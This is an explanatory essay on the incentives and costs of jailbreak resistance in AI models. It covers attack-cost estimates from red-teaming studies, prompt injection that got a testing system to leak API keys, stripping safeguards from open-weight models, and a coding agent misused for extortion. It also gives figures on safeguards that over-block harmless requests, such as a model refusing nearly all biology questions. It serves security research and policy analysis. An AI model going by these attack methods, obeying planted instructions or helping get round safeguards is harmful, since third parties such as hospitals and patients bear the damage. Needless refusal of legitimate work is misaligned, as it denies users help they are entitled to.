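# Incentives for AI developers to invest in jailbreak resistance

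## Jailbreaks, safeguards and who bears the harm

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards and obtain help the developer meant to block. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other crimes, but some users want that help. A model's jailbreak resistance is the effort, time or money these users need to get it. Raising it takes computing power and staff time and loses the developer some goodwill among honest users, while much of the harm from weak resistance falls on people who never bought anything from the company.

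Jailbreak resistance depends on incentives as well as engineering. Researchers in security economics, which studies how incentives affect security, have long held that bad incentives cause failures at least as often as bad design does. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) starts from this view.

Nobody in the industry promises to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the weakness to machine learning, because a model learns from examples which requests to refuse and which to answer, and no model gets every case right. Developers can still choose how difficult they make it to find a jailbreak.

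### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity, while a narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few. Some writers use "universal" more broadly, for jailbreaks that work across several domains. CNAS gives the example of an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked on questions about hacking, weapons and sexual content.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious crimes take many steps. Someone breaking into a company's network has to find a way in, gain wider access, locate the valuable data and get it out. With narrow jailbreaks, the attacker may need to find a new one for each step, whereas a universal jailbreak can be reused for the whole job and every later one until the developer notices.

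A narrow jailbreak can still be serious. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks lets reviewers raise the rating of a narrow one if a single answer is dangerous enough, for instance if it reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counts a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only requests that are probably harmless, many of which Claude Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic withdrew that model for almost three weeks in June 2026 after a US government order over a reported jailbreak.

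### What the safeguards do

Safeguards are everything that blocks misuse. Developers stack several kinds, an approach called defence in depth, because each kind fails some of the time.

Refusal training changes the model itself, teaching it to decline dangerous requests, including ones that imitate known jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, finds that nearly all leading models now go through this kind of training. The method is limited because developers need examples of a failure to train against it, so they have to keep patching the model as attackers look for new failures.

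A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. It can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one, which is a false positive. Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely harmless, so the model answers a borderline request only if it looks very clearly safe. This lets fewer dangerous requests through but interrupts more programmers during ordinary work.

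Access controls limit who may make a request, because the same request to break into a network may come from a tester hired by the network's owner or from someone planning a crime. Anthropic blocks such requests in Fable 5 until it can better verify who is asking. It offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a small set of trusted organisations.

Monitoring and account bans come later, when staff and automated systems review past use for patterns that no single request would reveal and close the accounts involved. A ban cannot undo an attack, but it shortens how long a jailbreak stays useful. It works less well when attackers use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who ran their attacks on stolen API keys, the credentials a business uses to connect its software to a model. The traffic therefore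 appeared to come from the keys' owners.

### A cyberattack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal subscribes to a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls, and uses a jailbreak to get help breaking into a hospital. The developer made the model and sells access to it. Business customers build products on it or give it to their staff, and ordinary users ask it for help with code and letters. The attacker is also a user, often a paying one. The hospital and its patients are third-party victims, who may have no dealings with the developer.

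Something close to this has happened. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the company described an extortionist who turned its coding agent, Claude Code, on at least 17 organisations, among them healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent harvested passwords, penetrated networks and helped decide which data to steal. The extortionist then threatened to publish the data, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. (A jailbreak is one route to such help. A request that looks innocent enough for no safeguard to catch it is another.)

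The attacker stands to gain the ransom. Anthropic found that AI reduces the skill and work each campaign requires while leaving the possible payoff much the same, so attackers now target victims who were previously not worth the effort. The developer also gains a little from the fees the account paid before it was banned.

The easiest harm to measure from a hospital data breach is the organisation's own financial loss, which averages $6.64 million according to an IBM study cited in *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026). Patients are harmed in other ways. In October 2026 a cyberattack led the University of New Mexico Health System to send ambulances to other hospitals and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics (Associated Press, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*, 2026). The system runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre,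 the highest grade of hospital for severe injuries (*Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances*, 2026). The attackers may not have used AI, but the case suggests who gets hurt when a hospital's computers go down. A patient whose ambulance is diverted has no contract with any AI developer and no say in how much it spends on safeguards.

Several parties could have prevented the imagined attack. The hospital could have required a second proof of identity at login, and limited the damage by dividing its network into isolated segments and keeping backups offline. Bengio and colleagues list all three measures. A business that resells access to the model could have checked who its users were. The developer could have made the jailbreak harder to find or noticed the campaign sooner. In the 2025 case, Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation, built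 a classifier to detect that kind of activity and passed technical details to the authorities. These steps help future targets more than they help the first 17 victims.

Organisations that might be attacked can also reduce the harm, and a hospital with bad backups has to fix them itself. But its precautions protect only that hospital, while a developer that makes its model harder to jailbreak protects every organisation the attacker might have chosen, including those that cannot afford a security team.

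### Why a developer stops spending too early

Economists use the term "externality" for harm that a transaction causes to people outside it. Here the transaction is the sale of model access to the attacker, and the hospital and its patients are outside it. The developer's private share is the fraction of the expected harm from misuse that the developer pays for through lawsuits, fines or lost business. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability.

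Each additional dollar a developer spends on safeguards usually prevents less harm than the one before. For society as a whole, spending should continue until another dollar prevents only a dollar of harm. A developer that considers only its own losses stops sooner. If it bears 5% of the harm, preventing $20 of harm saves it $1, so it has no financial reason to fund safeguards that prevent between $1 and $20 of harm per dollar spent, even though they are worth their cost to society.

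*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models the same gap for firms that deploy AI agents. If outsiders lose *e* times as much as the firm in a breach, the firm bears 1/(1 + *e*) of the total damage, or a tenth when *e* is nine. These firms use AI rather than develop it, and they suffer the breach themselves, whereas a developer whose model helped a stranger attack a hospital may lose nothing directly.

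A developer bears even less of the harm when nobody can trace it to a particular model. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (2026) describes an investigation by the security company Bitdefender into a ransomware attack on schools in Britain. The timing and style of the commands suggested that a language model was handling part of the intrusion, but the investigators could not establish which model it was, or whether it ran on the attacker's own machine or on a company's servers. Without that information, schools and newspapers cannot tell which developer to sue or blame. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

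Developers can also block too much. A hospital's security team may want a model's help in finding the hospital's weak points, and a safeguard that wrongly refuses the team leaves patients worse off. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to release AI systems, shows that a laboratory can prefer more restriction than is good for society, because restricted access protects its revenue while others bear the loss of benefits to defenders. But blocking more requests is only one way to raise resistance, and a crude one. The argument that developers stop investing too early applies most clearly to making safeguards more accurate, because the developer pays for the work while potential victims are better protected and honest users are wrongly refused less often.

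### Prompt injection hurts the customer

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material a model reads, to turn the model against its user. The material might be a web page or an email that an AI agent opens during a task. Developers often discuss prompt injections together with jailbreaks, since both use text to make a model do something it should not. The economics differ because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the harm falls on outsiders, while a prompt injection harms the user, who is often a paying customer.

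Anthropic documented a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in the automated testing system of a company that sells AI products. The system disclosed its credentials, including the company's API keys for several AI developers' models. The criminal then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. A business that loses its keys knows that it has been harmed and which supplier's model was involved. It can complain or switch suppliers, so the developer bears at least some of the harm through lost sales.

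The separation isn't complete, because the thief later used the stolen keys against unrelated targets, which put outsiders at risk too. Still, a developer can have a strong commercial reason to resist prompt injection and a weak one to resist jailbreaks, so an analyst can infer little about its motive to spend on jailbreak resistance from good results against prompt injection.

### The limit that open-weight models set

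All the safeguards described so far depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it can no longer enforce safeguards or recall the files. People who run their own copy can remove the refusal training and leave out the classifiers, and they have no account to ban. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that researchers spent just $200 to strip the safeguards from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, while preserving its general abilities.

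Measures the developer takes before release hold up better. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing dangerous material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful knowledge. Whether a developer does this is again a question of incentives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that open release can win a company users and undercut a competitor's product while third parties bear the harm from misuse.

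Open-weight models also limit what jailbreak resistance in a hosted model can achieve, because a determined attacker will use a freely downloadable model once it can do what the hosted one refuses to do. A jailbreak does harm to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

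In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. While such a lag lasts, defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers have its equal. Many would-be attackers also lack the skill to remove a large model's safeguards and run it themselves. AI Frontiers' suggestion that open models may make the security of closed ones moot is therefore too strong. Jailbreak resistance in a hosted model is valuable mostly because it delays attackers. That delay may matter a lot for a model that finds flaws no other can, and hardly at all for one that is already behind.

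### What would count as enough

"Adequate" resistance can mean the socially optimal level, where one more dollar of protection would prevent only one more dollar of harm to anyone. This is the right target in principle, but it is the hardest to find because it requires estimating harms that mostly haven't happened yet. A fixed minimum standard is easier to check. A regulator might require that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak in a set number of hours. But someone has to choose the number of hours, and that choice becomes outdated as attackers improve.

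Safeguards can also be considered adequate if they match the best current practice. Anyone can apply that test by comparing developers, but if every developer bears only a small share of the harm from jailbreaks, even the best may spend too little. Companies sometimes defend themselves with a looser test. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use across the industry, which compares it with ordinary practice rather than the best. A developer can pass that test and still fall well short of the social optimum.

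To appraise a developer's incentives, an analyst first needs the attack cost, the expected money or time an attacker spends to find a working jailbreak. Without it, nobody can tell how much protection a safeguard provides. The analyst also needs the cost of defence, including the loss of honest users driven away by false positives. The analyst can then compare the spending that is profitable for the developer with the spending that would serve the public, and check the predicted gap against the history of software security, where vendors have long sold products whose flaws hurt other people. The last step is to determine how much of the gap customers, reputation, liability and government each close.

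## Measuring what it costs to break a model's safeguards

Most public tests of safeguards measure a success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to test them, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In its November 2026 results, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a new index that combines a similar test with a check that the model still answers harmless requests.

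Success rates help in comparing models, but they leave out what each attempt costs, and two models with the same rate can differ greatly in security. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed against each model. On the first, every jailbreak works once in a hundred tries, so an attacker has to start again with each new request. On the second, one jailbreak in a hundred works every time and the rest never do, so an attacker who finds the one that works can reuse it for a whole campaign.

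The simplest estimate of the attack cost divides the cost of testing one candidate jailbreak by the share of candidates that work. If a test costs $4 and one candidate in 20 works, an attacker can expect to test 20 candidates and spend $80.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated attack costs for four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers built candidate attacks by combining 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, chose another 500. The researchers tried these attacks on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

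The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 for each domain, and running every candidate jailbreak on all of them would have cost too much. So they first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain if at least half succeeded. They tried the remaining candidates on 24 more requests, and ran those that succeeded on at least half of these on the full 72. They counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

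| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided candidates | Simple cost estimate | Corrected estimate for a single domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 | above $14,200 in every domain |
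| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 | above $14,200 in every domain |

About one in 16 candidates (63 in 1,000) worked on Grok 4.5, so the simple estimate of $58 per success implies that testing each candidate cost under $4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one in 56 worked, and the estimate of $278 per success implies a cost of about $5 per candidate. Gemini was almost five times as expensive to break mainly because fewer candidates worked on it.

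An appendix to the report replaces this estimate with a model of a careful attacker, who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in all. The expected cost is roughly:

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one passes × a correction for near-duplicates

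Screening saves a lot of money. If a tenth of candidates survive it, the average candidate takes 17.5 attempts instead of 103. The researchers estimate that breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards on chemical weapons costs $102 with screening and $719 without it.

The correction for near-duplicates raises the estimated cost when many of the working jailbreaks are variations on one idea. This is debatable because, in a random search, the expected number of tries depends on how many candidates work, regardless of how similar they are. Similarity matters more for how many would still work after a patch.

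The corrected figures can differ widely from the headline figures. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, while the appendix puts it at $206. The launch statement also puts the gap between the weakest and strongest models at more than a hundredfold. On the corrected figures, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is at least 139-fold for chemical weapons but may be as low as 69-fold for cyber. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

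These amounts cover only the fees for using the model, and they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They also depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Someone with the red-teamer's list would need to try 1.3 candidates on average to break Grok 4.5 and 2.2 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. For that person, the usage fees hardly matter compared with the years spent learning what works.

Grading errors probably made the two weaker models look safer than they are. Automated graders decided whether each answer helped with the harmful request. Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human judgements of 600 answers and found that the graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. However, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the answers counted as successful jailbreaks may have been wrong.

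### What a result of zero means

Timm and colleagues could calculate only a lower bound on the cost of breaking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share of working candidates could still be as high as three in 1,000, because a pool with that share would produce no successes about 5% of the time. This limit puts the lower bound on cost at $14,200, with 95% confidence.

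Statisticians call such a figure censored, meaning that the true value lies above it. Finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 by random search might cost $15,000 or $15 million, or the pool might contain none. The same $14,200 appears in all twelve cases in which the search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers therefore cannot tell from it which of the two strongest models is harder to break, or whether either has stronger biology safeguards than Grok 4.5.

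The red-teamer's candidate jailbreaks included ten universal ones for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, discussed this pattern in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for use. It is also easier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry. These factors explain part of the difference, but two companies that could protect one domain well sold models that were cheap to break in four others, while two competitors had protected all five.

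FAR.AI based a proposed industry minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, on the test. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds tested can reliably get it to help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use and have described publicly. A model that passes may still be insecure, but a failure means the developer has left out protection that competitors have shown to be practical.

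### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures resistance by how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that this time differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gave consistent times of 10 minutes at the start of a six-month period and seven hours at the end. Finding a jailbreak took five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

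Davies also compared jailbreak resistance with scores on tests of general ability, which accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore can't expect its models to become resistant just by making them more capable, and has to invest in resistance separately.

In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI also broke Claude Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to long agent tasks within days.

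Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. It tested GPT-5.5 at the end of June, about two months after AISI's result. OpenAI had updated its safeguards in the meantime, and the updates may have helped. AISI could not confirm that they did, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

The tests also measure different things. FAR.AI used static attacks, which are fixed in advance, while AISI's experts could study each failure and adjust. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat across so many candidates and requests, though they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. They also tested only chat, while AISI tested agents. A model can block every attack on a fixed list and still fail against a patient expert, and a small team working for a few hours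 may overlook a weakness that a cheap search through a thousand candidates would find.

At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for OpenAI's next model. Few criminals could hire AISI's staff at any wage. Gleave thought that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-protected models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Estimates for the strongest models range from hours to weeks, depending on the expert, the task and the date. An analyst should give separate costs for a novice with public tools and for a skilled team, rather than an average of the two.

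### When developers test themselves

Developers also publish their own results. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak against a new set of defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A month later AISI introduced an automated search method that CNAS describes as the strongest jailbreaking approach at the time. By June AISI had broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's January defences were an improvement over earlier ones, but the test covered only the attacks people were using that winter.

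A developer that tests its own model chooses the attackers, how much time they get, what counts as success and whether to publish the results. FAR.AI complains that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor, which shows whether safeguards have improved but not whether they are good enough or better than a competitor's. A company that bears little of the harm from jailbreaks also has little reason to search hard for failures that it would then have to fix or explain.

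Independent tests avoid that conflict but can become outdated in another way. Once a standard is public, a developer can train its safeguards against the kinds of attack the standard covers and pass without making them much harder to break by other means. FAR.AI intends to revise its standard as attacks change and add new models as they come out. The July ranking already needs updating because Google and OpenAI have released newer models.

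### Why one gap is enough

FAR.AI's 67 techniques can form more than 100 million candidate attacks. If only one in a million worked, there would still be about a hundred working attacks. The developer would have to block all of them, along with every attack nobody has thought of yet, because an attacker needs only one.

An attack cost measures the difficulty of finding a jailbreak, so it overstates the difficulty for later users, who can copy the jailbreak for free. A universal jailbreak that took $14,200 to find costs each person $14.20 if a thousand people split the expense, and costs later users nothing if the finder posts it online. CNAS therefore recommends that officials judging a jailbreak's severity consider how many people could obtain or reproduce it.

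An attacker refused by one model can also try another, so the relevant figure is the lowest cost of breaking any model that can do the job. For chemical weapons, FAR.AI's corrected estimates were $102 for Grok 4.5, $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the other two. If Anthropic had doubled the cost of breaking its model, an attacker who could use any of the four would still have paid $102. If SpaceXAI had matched Anthropic, the lowest cost would have risen to $307, and if Google had matched it too, to more than $14,200.

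The public benefit of one developer's spending on safeguards depends on what other developers do. A company with strong safeguards may protect few people by improving them further, because the attackers it turns away turn to other models. The companies with the weakest safeguards could do more good by improving theirs, but they may have little financial reason to.

Even if every hosted model becomes harder to break, attackers can turn to open-weight models. Davies found these 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading one, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Gleave expects that if all American developers adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

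But attackers rarely all switch to a weaker model, because it may lack the ability they need and switching takes time. Each failed attempt on a hosted model may also lead an attacker to give up or attract attention. Strong safeguards on the most capable model are therefore worth more than the comparison of prices suggests.

### What the developer has on its side

A developer that hosts its own model can fix a jailbreak for all users at once by changing the classifier or the model on its servers. Every copy of the jailbreak may then stop working, including copies the developer has never seen. Attackers therefore have less reason to pay for a jailbreak, because they can't know how long it will last.

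The developer can also see an attacker searching for a jailbreak. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models it tested, and a criminal who copied its method would leave many harmful requests in the developer's logs. The developer could use those requests to find the account and train better classifiers, but it would have no such record if the attacker worked on a downloaded model.

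Account bans make searching more expensive if a new account costs something. If a developer requires a $50 deposit and an attacker forfeits it after every ten candidates, each candidate costs $5 more. On FAR.AI's simple estimates, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 would rise from $58 to about $137, and the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro would double to about $556. Bans currently add much less to the cost because resellers offer cheap access to new accounts. Gleave favours a minimum deposit because it would make replacing accounts expensive without requiring customers to prove their identity.

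Gleave has worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade and believed for most of that time that attackers would keep the advantage. Gleave now thinks that defenders can have the advantage against people who want detailed help with a harmful project, because a model has to understand the request and cooperate over thousands of words, which gives a monitor many chances to detect the misuse. Gleave is less hopeful about cyberattacks, because harmful and legitimate programming look much alike and programmers provide much of AI developers' revenue.

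### Deterring an attacker or delaying one

A higher attack cost deters people who expect to gain less than they would spend. Someone hoping to make $1,000 from a scam might pay $58 for a jailbreak but not $14,200. The higher cost would mostly just delay someone like the Claude Code extortionist, because a $14,200 jailbreak is worth buying if it raises the chance of collecting a $500,000 ransom by three percentage points.

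*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. The defender moves first and decides how much to spend on discovery, which finds weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and on repair, which ends a compromise sooner. The attacker then decides how hard to search.

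A defender facing a fixed, finite set of possible attacks eventually blocks all of them if every round of testing has some minimum chance of finding each remaining weakness, the defender fixes every weakness found, and later updates don't undo earlier fixes. With *N* possible attacks and a chance of at least *ε* of finding each one in a round, the probability that any remains after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*. For 10,000 attacks and a 1% chance, the defender needs about 1,200 rounds, or more than three years of daily testing, to be 95% sure of having blocked them all.

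Real models do not have a fixed set of weaknesses, because longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender may then eventually block every particular attack and still always have some attack open. Similarly, if someone removes one item a day from an endless list, each item may eventually go, but the list never becomes empty. Such repairs therefore only delay an attacker who keeps searching.

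To deter attackers, a developer has to make searching for jailbreaks unprofitable. Finding flaws lowers the chance that a search succeeds, and fixing them quickly reduces what a success is worth. In the paper's numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten compromises without making them less likely. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and earns a criminal $5,000 a day. The criminal makes $35,800 if the developer takes ten days to notice and fix it, but loses $4,200 if the developer takes two, and so has no reason to start.

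Patching a jailbreak quickly does little against an attacker who needs only one answer, such as someone seeking instructions for a biological weapon. To stop such attacks, the developer has to spend on preventing the first successful jailbreak. Quick detection may be the better investment against ransomware or fraud that needs a model's help for weeks.

The assumption that updates preserve earlier protection is strong. Grok 4.5 blocked the biology jailbreaks that had worked on its predecessor, but in every other area it did no better or did worse. In the economic model, a defender may also decide not to pay for deterrence. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice can be to fund discovery, repair, both or neither. A developer that bears only a small part of the harm has less reason to fund either, even when deterring an attacker would cost little compared with the damage to the victims.

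## Counting what safeguards cost the developer

To make a model harder to jailbreak, a developer has to pay researchers, run safety classifiers alongside the model and find people to attack it. The developer may also have to delay the model's release, and it loses business when its safeguards block harmless requests. No leading developer publishes a total budget for safeguards, so an analyst has to estimate the costs from research papers, launch announcements and outside tests.

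Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from one model and spends half of that on computing to answer customers' requests. These numbers are invented, but they give a common scale for judging which safeguard costs are large.

### Staff and red-teaming

In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It has not published the headcount or the cost. A full accounting would also include the work those people stopped doing on their previous teams.

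An earlier project gives a rough idea of labour costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 authors, all at Anthropic. If they had all worked on the project full time for six months, at an assumed $500,000 a year each, their labour would have cost about $7 million. Some probably did much less, but the project covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the invented developer employs 100 safeguards staff at the same rate, their labour costs $50 million a year.

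Red-teaming is cheaper. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 people to attack a model and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. They estimate that about 183 people took an active part and spent roughly 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for an expert, the same work would have cost $944,000. A bounty costs less because most testers fail and earn little or nothing.

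Cheap testing can miss universal jailbreaks. Anthropic later raised the top reward to $35,000, and bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in one of its newer classifier systems. But experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The developer also has to check the software around the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak in the 2025 programme turned out to be a bug that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it.

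### The falling cost of computing

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a written list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model turns the list into many example conversations, and the developer trains the classifiers on them. In the 2025 system, one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer as the model wrote it, so the second classifier could cut the answer off partway.

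The prototype that the bounty hunters attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, too many for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the prototype's red-teaming result doesn't apply to it.

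For the invented developer, an overhead of 23.7% comes to $237 million a year, almost five times its staff costs.

Cunningham and colleagues worked to reduce this cost. They began with a single classifier that read the request and answer together. Red-teamers found serious jailbreaks about half as often, but computing costs rose by 50%. The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Later they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

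| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million red-team queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here means one that got useful answers to at least six of eight test questions. Red-teamers found only one against the final system, so its lead over the two earlier systems may be luck. The fall in computing cost is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a new overhead of roughly 1%, which would cost the hypothetical developer $10 million a year instead of $237 million. The 1% is for Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage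 to the cost of a small one.

The new system cut refusals by about a third, less than the 87% drop Anthropic reports. Anthropic's figure compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% given in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and ran it on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the new one, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in return for much less computation.

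### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 for each success. The general formula is:

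harmless requests blocked per success = (false-positive rate × harmless requests) ÷ (catch rate × harmful requests)

A perfect catch rate would only reduce the figure from 105 to 100, whereas a lower false-positive rate makes a large difference:

| Classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocks 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Wrongly blocks 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 40 |
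| Wrongly blocks 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 5 |
| Wrongly blocks 1%, but exempts verified professionals | 95 | 2,000 | 21 |

The last row assumes that 80% of the wrongly blocked requests come from professionals, such as security testers and biologists, whose identity and work the developer can check. It also assumes that no attacker gets into a verified account. If attackers sent 19 of the 95 harmful requests through stolen verified accounts, the ratio would rise only to 26, but those 19 requests would get through, and a developer that looked only at false positives would miss them.

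Catching the last few harmful requests can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose the developer makes the first classifier stricter, so that it catches 99 harmful requests but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. It now stops four more harmful requests and blocks almost 10,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. This may be worthwhile if a single answer could help someone build a biological weapon, but it makes little sense if the attacker could find the answer with a search engine.

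### What Fable 5 blocked

Fable 5's classifiers block a range of probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic made this margin much wider than at any earlier launch. A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only the requests inside it.

In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Its January classifiers had refused far less, 0.05% of requests, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Although each topic had become less burdensome to guard, Fable 5's classifiers covered many more of them: cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one.

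The average hides large differences between customers, because a biologist would have run into the safeguards constantly and an accountant might never have noticed them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from outside testers. Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' general index to the weaker model. Vals AI, another tester, found that the model refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity. When Vals counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

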